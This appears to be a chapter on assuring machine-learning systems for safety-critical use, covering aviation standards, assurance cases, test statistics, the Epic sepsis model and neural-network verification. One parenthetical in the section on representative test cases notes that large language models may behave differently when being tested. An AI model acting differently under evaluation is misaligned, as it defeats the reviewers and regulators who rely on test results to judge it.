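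The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. EUROCAE, the European standards body, once listed it for the end of 2025. In August 2025 the working group gave the FAA a new target of June 2026 in its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). By then, a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In October 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. It listed the companion document on use cases as due in mid-2027.

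The first version will cover only frozen models trained on labelled data, and airborne software no more critical than Level C, which is also EASA's limit for now. Air traffic control software has its own scale, and there the draft goes one level higher than EASA will initially accept.

Meanwhile, regulators decide case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case in the United States. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company chose a Level D function. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its design domain, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. Although the network was only one part of a larger system,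 the FAA did not relax its demands.

### Good process and good products

A developer can follow every step in the W and still deliver a bad model. The customs agency might document its images carefully, keep the test data separate and have outsiders check everything. But if nobody listed fruit as a kind of cargo, the model could miss all the drugs under fruit even though the paperwork was in order.

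Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a similar concern about the draft standard, which it thinks emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model and show that it meets them. These requirements would cover how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how it behaves inside and outside its design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data span all valid inputs.

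The working group told the FAA that its draft takes a performance-based approach, and the W-shaped development process includes tests of both the trained model and the installed one. The two sides therefore differ more in emphasis than in principle. But the FAA has a point, because process evidence gives less assurance about a learned model than about conventional software, where reviewers can also read the code.

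Process records are more useful for discrediting a test score than for improving it. If they show that forty test images were also in the training data, the official should disregard the result until the test is repeated with images that were not. If they show no such mistake, the official can accept the score as measured, but careful work does not make a 91% catch rate high enough.

### An assurance case for the customs model

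The official still needs a reason to believe that the records show the system is acceptable. An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) survey the evidence developers can gather at each stage from data collection to deployment, and note that the argument built on this evidence must also be credible.

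Suppose the agency's main claim is that, over the next year, the model will flag at least 95% of the containers at this port that hold contraband. It could divide the claim into four parts. The last column gives a defeater for each, which is a stated reason why the argument might fail:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test images represent the containers that will arrive | Domain description and image sources | Smugglers keep using the same methods | All the images show containers that officers chose to open |
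| The labels are right | Search reports | A search finds whatever is there | Officers overlooked well-hidden contraband |
| The model catches at least 95% on the test images | Test report | The test images are new to the model | Some containers went through the scanner twice and ended up in both training and test data |
| The installed program gives the same answers as the trained model | Comparison of outputs on both computers | The scanners' settings stay the same | The supplier updates the scanners' image software |

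The main claim is reasonable if all four sub-claims hold and the test is large enough that its result is unlikely to be due to chance. If any sub-claim fails, the other three cannot make up for it.

Some defeaters are easy to deal with. The agency can compare container numbers and remove any that appear in both data sets, and it can require the supplier to announce updates.

The one about opened containers is much harder. Officers open containers that look suspicious, so the agency knows nothing about contraband that has never aroused suspicion. Suppose officers opened 10,000 containers and found contraband in 500, of which the model flags 480, or 96%. Another 90,000 containers passed unopened, and 300 of them held contraband of kinds the officers did not suspect. The model's training data included no such cases, and it flags only half of them. It therefore flags 630 of the 800 containers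 with contraband, or 79%, even though the test report's 96% is accurate for the opened containers.

To find out, the agency would have to open containers at random. Only one in 300 of the unopened containers holds contraband, so 3,000 random openings would turn up about ten cases, too few to measure a catch rate well. The agency could also narrow its main claim to the kinds of contraband officers already find, which is easier to defend but makes the model less valuable. Or the official could accept the doubt and record it as a remaining risk.

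AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a stage-based process for building safety cases for machine-learning components (Tan, 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*). A team working in stages can discover during data collection that it has no images of unsuspected containers, while it can still arrange to open some at random. If it writes the case after training, it has a strong incentive to explain the gap away.

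Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a way to strengthen cases made of claims, arguments and evidence. Tan also cites later work in which they argue that the design of a system should compensate when developers can offer only weak assurance for a component. At the port, officers could keep opening some containers that the model did not flag, or a simpler program could check the declared weights independently.

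### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. They start from the claim that it is acceptable and look for supporting evidence, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits a conclusion one already holds. The customs team could fill the last column with defeaters it can answer and leave out the unopened containers. The document would look thorough, with every objection resolved, and a reader might trust the model more than if there had been no case.

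This is a serious objection, and asking the authors to be more self-critical will not remove it. Having somebody else write the defeaters helps, for the same reason that independent staff carry out verification. The questions EASA suggested to other regulators in September 2026 are a reasonable start. They include what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and rare cases as well as normal ones. The agency should also leave unanswered defeaters in the document, because a case with a reassuring answer to every doubt is more likely to be incomplete than one with a few open problems.

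Even so, outsiders can only write down the defeaters they think of, and they may know less about smuggling than the officers do.

The best argument for assurance cases is that they record assumptions an approval would depend on anyway. If the official signs based on the 96% score alone, the approval still depends on the assumption that unopened containers resemble opened ones, but nobody has written this down, so nobody is responsible for checking it. Once the assumption is in the assurance case, a customs officer who knows nothing about neural networks can read it and object that smugglers choose hiding places to avoid suspicion.

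## How much testing can show about error rates

The customs model's 96% catch rate comes from a limited number of images, so some of it may be luck. Statisticians can calculate how much luck could have affected the rate, and the agency can use that calculation to work out how many images it needs before it can claim anything about the model's miss rate.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the model's true miss rate is *p*, and testers show it *n* independent images of containers that hold contraband. The chance that it catches the first one is 1 − *p*, the chance that it catches the first two is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that it catches all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect result is good evidence only if a bad model would rarely achieve it. If the testers accept a 5% risk of being fooled, they need enough images that

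(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A model with a 5% miss rate has a 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051 chance of getting through 58 images without a miss and a 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048 chance of getting through 59, so the test needs 59 images to bring that chance below 5%. A model with a higher miss rate is less likely to pass. When the miss rate *p* is small, the number of images needed, *n*, is roughly 3/*p*.

The agency can allow some misses if it uses more images. Each test below gives a model with a 5% miss rate at most a 5% chance of passing. The last two columns show how better models do:

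| Misses allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 4% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 9% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 11% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 12% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 14% | 93% |

A model with a 4% miss rate meets the requirement, yet it fails the 59-image test about 91% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a model falls short of the requirement. To give this model an 80% chance of passing, the agency would need about 2,700 contraband images. Models that are far better than the requirement are much more likely to pass a small test.

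The agency must choose a row before it sees any results. Suppose it plans to use 59 images, sees one miss, and adds 34 more images to reach the second row. This gives a model with a 5% miss rate a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%. NASA's requirement that projects settle their verification plan early prevents this.

In the earlier example, the model flagged 480 of 500 containers with contraband and missed 20. That result is also weaker evidence than it first appeared, because a model with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would do at least that well about 18% of the time. With 500 images, the agency could claim a miss rate below 5% only if the model missed 16 or fewer.

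A model that passes a test at 95% confidence can still have more than a 5% chance of being bad. Suppose developers submit 100 models to the 59-image test, 90 bad ones with a 6% miss rate and 10 good ones with a 1% miss rate. On average, 2.3 of the bad models and 5.5 of the good ones pass, so about 30% of the models that pass are bad. If most of the submitted models had been good, a model that passed would be more likely to be good. This is one reason to look at how a developer works as well as at the score.

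### Rates too low to test

Two papers in 1993 examined how much testing can show about software whose failure might kill people. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

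The zero-failure rule applies to hours of operation as well as images. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine 342,000 years, or 10,000 machines 34 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a target ten times stricter, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. If a system just met this target, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce their first failure.

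Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem. In an experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If later fixes had kept helping at the same rate, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the target. The last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures usually show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

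Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem through the beliefs of an observer who initially knows nothing about a program's reliability. After the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the observer should give it this chance of running for another *t* hours:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer with no other information should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Greater confidence requires good prior reasons to trust the program, and such reasons are hard to find. By a similar calculation, if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. This is encouraging, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, which is far higher than one in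 a billion.

Another idea is to build several versions of the program and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. However, Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two networks that learned from the same images are also likely to fail together more often than if they were independent. If their shared failures are rare, testers would again need an impossible amount of time to measure them.

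For conventional software, aviation regulators accept evidence about development, such as the code reviews and coverage measurements in DO-178C, instead of test results. Littlewood and Strigini objected to this in 1993 because following good practice doesn't show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. A developer who wanted to use a learned model where failure could be catastrophic would lack both the test results and most of the evidence about development.

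Faster computers have helped somewhat. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that simulation now makes very long tests feasible, but that doubts then shift to the accuracy of the simulator and of the program that marks the answers. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Their main conclusion still stands, and it leaves officials with an uncomfortable choice between refusing the system and openly accepting a less demanding requirement, which is a political decision about risk.

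The customs model processes an image in a fraction of a second, so the main difficulty in testing it is getting labels, which requires opening containers. If officers find contraband in 5% of the containers they open, they must open about 1,180 to get 59 contraband images. If one in 300 of the containers they leave unopened holds contraband they didn't suspect, the agency would have to open about 17,700 of those at random to get 59 images of such cases. If it opened only 3,000 and the model caught all ten cases found there, the agency could claim only that the model misses fewer than 26% of such cases.

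### Driverless cars

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven by humans. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock use the zero-failure rule to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

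This test, like the 59-image test, often rejects good systems. If driverless cars killed 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers, they would have only about a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet. Even then, the test would show the improvement only half the time.

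Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. This was still less than Kalra and Paddock's minimum mileage for assessing death rates, and if Waymo changed the software during that time, no single version drove all those miles.

Testing gives much better evidence about more common events. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. By 2026, Waymo's cars had driven enough for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute also notes that companies must report crashes to the US government but not the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

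A review can establish that a system has fewer ordinary accidents long before it can establish anything about deaths. It may be reasonable to infer fewer deaths from fewer accidents if the same mistakes cause both, but a driverless car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still have a rare, deadly fault.

### Independent and representative cases

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Suppose the agency's test set has 60 contraband images, but they come from 12 shipments, each with five nearly identical containers. If the model catches one container in a shipment, it catches all five, so the test has only 12 independent cases. A model that misses 5% of shipments would get a perfect score 54% of the time, compared with about 5% if all 60 images were independent.

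The cases must also be representative of the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. Conditions at the port may also change after approval. (With large language models, reviewers also have to consider whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested.)

Small groups need their own samples. If pistols make up 3% of contraband, as in the earlier example, a 59-image test has a 17% chance of containing no pistols. To claim a miss rate below 5% for pistols, the agency needs 59 pistol images, and getting that many by random sampling would take nearly 2,000 contraband images.

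The number of images needed rises quickly if the agency wants the same assurance for every group. Two scanners and three types of cargo make six combinations, which need 354 images. If the agency allows no misses, even a model with a 1% miss rate in every group has only a 3% chance of passing all six tests. The agency could allow a few misses and collect more images, or decide which groups matter enough to need separate tests. Either way, it should state which groups it did not test.

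### Reusing a test set

Suppose a model with a 7% miss rate takes the 59-image test. Its chance of passing is about 1.4%. But if the developer submits ten such models, and their misses fall on different images independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.93⁵⁹)¹⁰ ≈ 13%

With fifty models, the chance is about 50%. In practice, models trained on the same data often miss the same images, which makes lucky passes less common.

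If the agency knows in advance that there will be ten candidates, it can make the test stricter, so that each has only a 0.5% chance of passing by luck. This keeps the chance that at least one passes by luck below 5%, even if the misses are not independent. Each candidate must then be tested on 104 images with no misses, which is not a large increase.

The situation is worse when developers learn from each attempt. Suppose the agency uses the same 59 images at every annual review and tells the developer which ones the model missed. The developer can add similar images to the training data, and the next model will do better on the test without necessarily doing better on new containers. Telling the developer only the number of misses reveals less, but a developer with many attempts can still keep whichever changes raise the score.

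How much the agency reveals therefore matters as much as how many attempts it allows. If it reports only that a model failed, and stops testing once a model passes, the correction for ten attempts still works, because each new model can depend only on the fact that the earlier ones failed, not on which images they missed or how many.

Computer scientists have also developed the reusable holdout, a technique that lets developers use one test set many times. Developers submit each model to a program instead of accessing the test data directly. The program compares the model's score on the test data with its score on other data the developer already has. If the two are close, the program returns the score on the developer's own data, which the developer could have calculated anyway and which reveals almost nothing new. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with a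 small random error added. The program also adds randomness to the threshold and stops answering after a set number of large differences.

The technique works best with thousands of test cases. With 59 images, a single miss changes the score by 1.7 percentage points, so random errors large enough to hide the effect of one image would also hide the difference between a 4% and a 6% miss rate. A large network may also have memorised its training images. Its training score would then nearly always differ from its test score, and these differences would soon use up the allowance. The developer would need to compare the test score with the score on a separate set of images that the network had not learned from.

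A simpler option for most agencies is to use new test data for each review. The customs agency finds new contraband every year, so it can keep some images of it secret, use them for one review, and then give them to the developer as training data. It should also record every time somebody runs a model on the secret images.

### Equal scores, different models

Models that will behave differently in use can get nearly the same score, even on a large, fresh test set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, the 50 networks had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7%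 and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Which of them it produces is more or less arbitrary. The bear detector's problem is different. If snow appears behind every bear, training encourages all the networks to rely on it. When training is underspecified, some of the networks may have learned the right thing and others not, and the test can't show which.

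The researchers found a similar effect in a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The versions varied more on those photographs than on the ordinary test set, and the researchers calculated that chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. A clinic with that type of camera could have received a better or worse version, and the test report would not have shown which.

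They also tested ten versions of a model for skin conditions. For one skin type, with 798 images, they found signs that the model's accuracy varied more than chance would explain. For another, they had only 109 images, too few to tell whether it did. They describe the skin results as exploratory.

Underspecification weakens the evidence from process records as well as from test scores. Two customs models could have identical records for data, training and testing, apart from the random numbers used in training, and still give very different results on images from a new scanner. The official should therefore approve one specific set of weights and ask for tests under the unusual conditions that matter most at the port. The agency could also train several copies of the model and run those tests on each. If the copies' results differ widely, the ordinary test score is weak evidence of how the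 model will perform under those conditions.

This is a reason to test more. D'Amour and colleagues found differences between models by testing them under conditions that the ordinary test set lacked. They also suggest that developers can steer training towards models that behave well in such conditions without lowering the score on the ordinary test set.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. From 2021, several outside teams tested the model and found that it did poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these tests, which took place in two county emergency departments.

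Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest some reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For example, the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. Epic released a second version in 2022, and by August 2025 it reported that 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

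Wong and colleagues tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems, and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, so in this case its estimate was fairly accurate.

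The second version is clearly better, but a hospital could not have predicted its own results from the average. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, and another at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the study doesn't show how well the model works without that step.

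The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. At the University of Michigan, these exclusions removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If we count those as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

What counts as one test case can matter even more. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient may have dozens of them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways, using a version of the model without local adjustments:

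| Way of counting | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| One score per hospital stay: the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay for patients without it | 0.86 | 6 |
| Repeated scores during the stay, each compared with the next eight hours | 0.62 | 24 |

Counting by hospital stay shows whether the model ever gave a timely warning, but it depends on knowing which eight hours to look at, which doctors can't know in advance. Counting repeated scores is closer to how doctors experience the alerts, though the result depends on the time window the researchers choose. A hospital that bought the model because of the 0.86 might get more false alerts than it expected.

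A model can perform much worse on a subgroup than its overall score suggests. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% of those in patients under 34. That group had only 54 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the overall rate.

Like the customs agency with its unopened containers, the hospitals could miss cases without knowing it. Both studies counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and tested a body fluid for infection, so a case that both the doctors and the model overlooked did not count as a miss. Wong and colleagues also warn that an alert may prompt a doctor to order those tests, which can make the alert look correct. They found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced. This makes a large effect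 of that kind less likely, but it does not reveal the cases that nobody recognised.

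## What a mathematical proof about a neural network covers

For some neural networks, engineers can prove a statement about every input in a specified region, including inputs that nobody has tried. Unlike a test result, the proof involves no sampling and needs no confidence level. A reviewer still has to check exactly what the engineers proved.

### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

Engineers look for such proofs with a program called a verifier. They give it a frozen network, a region of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question as

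for every input *x*: if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*f*(*x*))

where *f* is the network, *P* describes the region and *Q* describes acceptable outputs. This has the same form as Goodloe's definition of a correct program, so somebody must be able to write down *P* and *Q*.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. It finds one, shows that none exists, or gives no answer, often because it ran out of time. A reviewer can conclude nothing about the network when the verifier gives no answer, so that result does not count as even a weak pass.

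### A network with two neurons

Engineers use the name ReLU for a neuron's choice of its sum or zero, whichever is larger, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−1) = 0. Suppose a network takes one number *x* between 0 and 1 and calculates

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.1)

The engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.5.

The quickest method is to work out the lowest and highest value at each step. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's sum lies between −0.1 and 0.9, so its output lies between 0 and 0.9. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. These interval bounds are correct, but they don't settle the question because 1 is more than 0.5. The difference can't actually reach 1, because the first neuron outputs 1 only when *x* = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when *x* is 0.1 or less.

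An exact method splits the problem at *x* = 0.1, where the second neuron switches on. Below that point the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which lies between 0 and 0.1. Above it both neurons are on, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.1) = 0.1. The true range is 0 to 0.1, so the property holds. If the engineers had required *y* never to exceed 0.05, the verifier could have returned *x* = 0.08 as a counterexample.

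Splitting works because the network is a linear formula within each case, and there are good methods for solving linear problems. But each neuron can be on or off, so *n* neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

But many combinations never occur. In the example, the first neuron is never off for any positive input, so only the second needs a split. A verifier can also get better bounds by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For *x* between 0 and 1, the second neuron's output is at least *x* − 0.1 and at most 0.9*x*. Subtracting these from *x* shows that *y* is at most 0.1 and at least 0.1*x*, which gives the true range without any split. In larger networks, the lines fit less well from layer to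 layer, and the verifier still has to split some neurons.

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, call a method complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Incomplete methods, such as interval bounds, handle larger networks but can raise false alarms.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft computers. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict,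 or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers had previously checked the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the zero-failure rule, a perfect result would show only that the system fails in fewer than about 2 in a million encounters like the simulated ones. But earlier verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

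Katz and colleagues built a verifier, Reluplex, that puts off splitting as long as it can. It writes the network as linear equations and searches for a counterexample while temporarily ignoring some of the on-or-off rules. It then repairs the rules that the candidate breaks, and splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Often, splitting about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. These are some of the results:

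| Property | Result | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked | 5 hours |
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
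| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked | – |

The 35 counterexamples did not each lead to a repair. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. The experts judged this acceptable, so the property was wrong rather than the networks. A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, but someone who knows about aircraft still has to decide which of the two to change.

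### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported eleven. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit.

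The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds neurons with straight lines and splits cases on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between sets of problems:

| Problems | Weights in each network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
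| Photographs, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs, with small changes to every pixel | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Photographs, using small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

Three verifiers settled every ACAS Xu problem within the time limit of just under two minutes, most of them in a few seconds. The problems included the property about strong turns, which Reluplex had been unable to settle.

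The 94% depends on the problems chosen for the competition, so it does not show how likely a verifier is to settle an agency's own question. People who propose problems choose networks and time limits that make the competition worthwhile, and nearly a third of the problems came from one set about classifying sentences, with networks of only 4,000 weights. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Verifiers could handle a network with 138 million weights for the changes in question, but not transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, far more than any network in the competition.

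Verifiers are also software, and they make errors. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 verifiers. Agate accounted for 955 of these, which its developer blames on a late bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had none on record, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A reviewer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that none exists is much harder. On the small transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best reported 123. ACT's results may have been correct, but the problem set excluded most cases with known counterexamples, so a verifier that returned "proved" every time would also have looked good. The organisers hope eventually to require a written proof that another program can check. Until then, an official could reasonably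 ask for the same result from two verifiers built by different teams.

### Stable answers and right answers

Many of the competition's problems are about robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not alter the answer. For a particular image *a* and a tolerance ε, it says:

if no pixel of *x* differs from the same pixel of *a* by more than ε, the network gives *x* the same answer as *a*.

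A typical tolerance is 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. If the customs model misses a pistol in a test image, a verifier might prove that it also misses the pistol in every version of that image within the tolerance. A model that never flags anything would pass every robustness check because its output never changes.

Developers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and provably still would under small changes. One network in the 2026 competition, trained on tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, classified 85% of 10,000 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 60% for changes of up to 2/255, and the verifier ran out of time on another 14%, even with 1,000 seconds for each image. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, classified only 58% correctly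 and had a certified accuracy of 35%. An agency may therefore have to accept lower ordinary accuracy to get a model that is easier to prove things about.

Certified accuracy is still a test score, because each proof covers only small changes to one test image. An image of a new container will differ from every test image by far more than one step of brightness per pixel. The agency could run the verifier on the new image, but it would learn only whether small brightness changes would alter the model's answer.

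Robustness proofs are most useful when the concern is small changes to the input. If the customs agency is worried about faint scanner noise or slight tampering with the image files, a proof covers every disturbance up to the tolerance, while a test covers only the ones the testers tried. Such a proof is a strong form of the robustness evidence that EASA asks for.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

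Many verifiers calculate as if numbers had unlimited digits, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. In the two-neuron example, we proved that *y* never exceeds 0.1. A computer using ordinary 64-bit numbers gives *y* = 0.10000000000000003 when *x* = 0.45, so the program violates the property even though the proof is correct.

An excess this small rarely matters, and engineers can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter property than they need. This requires a proven limit on the rounding errors. Nobody had one for the helicopter weight estimator, so a proof about the trained version would not automatically apply to the version on the helicopter.

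The verifier may round its own numbers too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and they say their safeguards do not guarantee a correct result. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the stated region, and the organisers check it by running it through one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, they neither penalise the verifier nor use the result against a rival's proof. They admit that a borderline case could come out differently on other software.

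Engineers usually translate a network into a standard file format, ONNX, before verifying it. Cordeiro and colleagues criticize ONNX for lacking a formal definition of what its operations mean. The evidence therefore has to show that the program in service does the same calculations as the verified file.

### Pixels, runways and cargo

The prototype that reads airport signs had to recognise them from less than 75 metres away. To prove that it does, engineers would have to describe every possible image of a sign at that distance, in any permitted light and from any angle, as a region of pixel values. Nobody knows how to do that. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between the problem and the network's numerical inputs the "embedding gap", and note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Here, the specification is missing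 for the inputs as well as the outputs.

Researchers have tried to model physical conditions more closely. In one set of 100 problems from the 2026 competition, a camera moves while a network identifies an indoor object. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach is to train a second network that generates images. For a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers built a generator that produces the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined it to the steering network so that the verifier could work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine verifiers settled all 60 of these problems. Describing the inputs this way is an improvement because an engineer can say what a heading error of two degrees means. However,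 the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which excludes a wet taxiway if it never learned to generate one.

The customs agency would have an even harder time, because a generator would need to draw contraband everywhere smugglers might hide it, and the agency doesn't know all those places.

### Where a proof is worth the effort

Proofs work best for small networks with a few inputs that have a physical meaning. For ACAS Xu, engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a range of distances, angles and speeds, and specify which advice would be wrong. A proof over that range covers a whole kind of encounter rather than only inputs close to one example. Verification also takes only seconds, so the developer can easily repeat it whenever the weights change, as they must.

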